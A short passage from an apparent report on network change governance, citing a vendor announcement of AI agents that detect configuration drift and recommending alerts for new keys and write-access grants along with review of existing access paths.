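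Network vendors also sell continuous drift detection. Help Net Security's *Blue Planet helps service providers reduce risk with unified network change governance* (2026) announces a product that tracks configuration changes across equipment from several manufacturers and includes ready-made AI agents that look for drift. The announcement gives no figures on how much drift the agents find or miss. A customer should add those agents to the register too, and check whether they can correct drift or only report it.

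Most of these tools respond to events, so they will not find a script that has not yet run. Operators can reduce this risk by also setting alerts for new keys and new grants of write access, since most unused access paths start with one or the other. Someone still has to review the "can write" list to find paths that existed before the alerts were set up.
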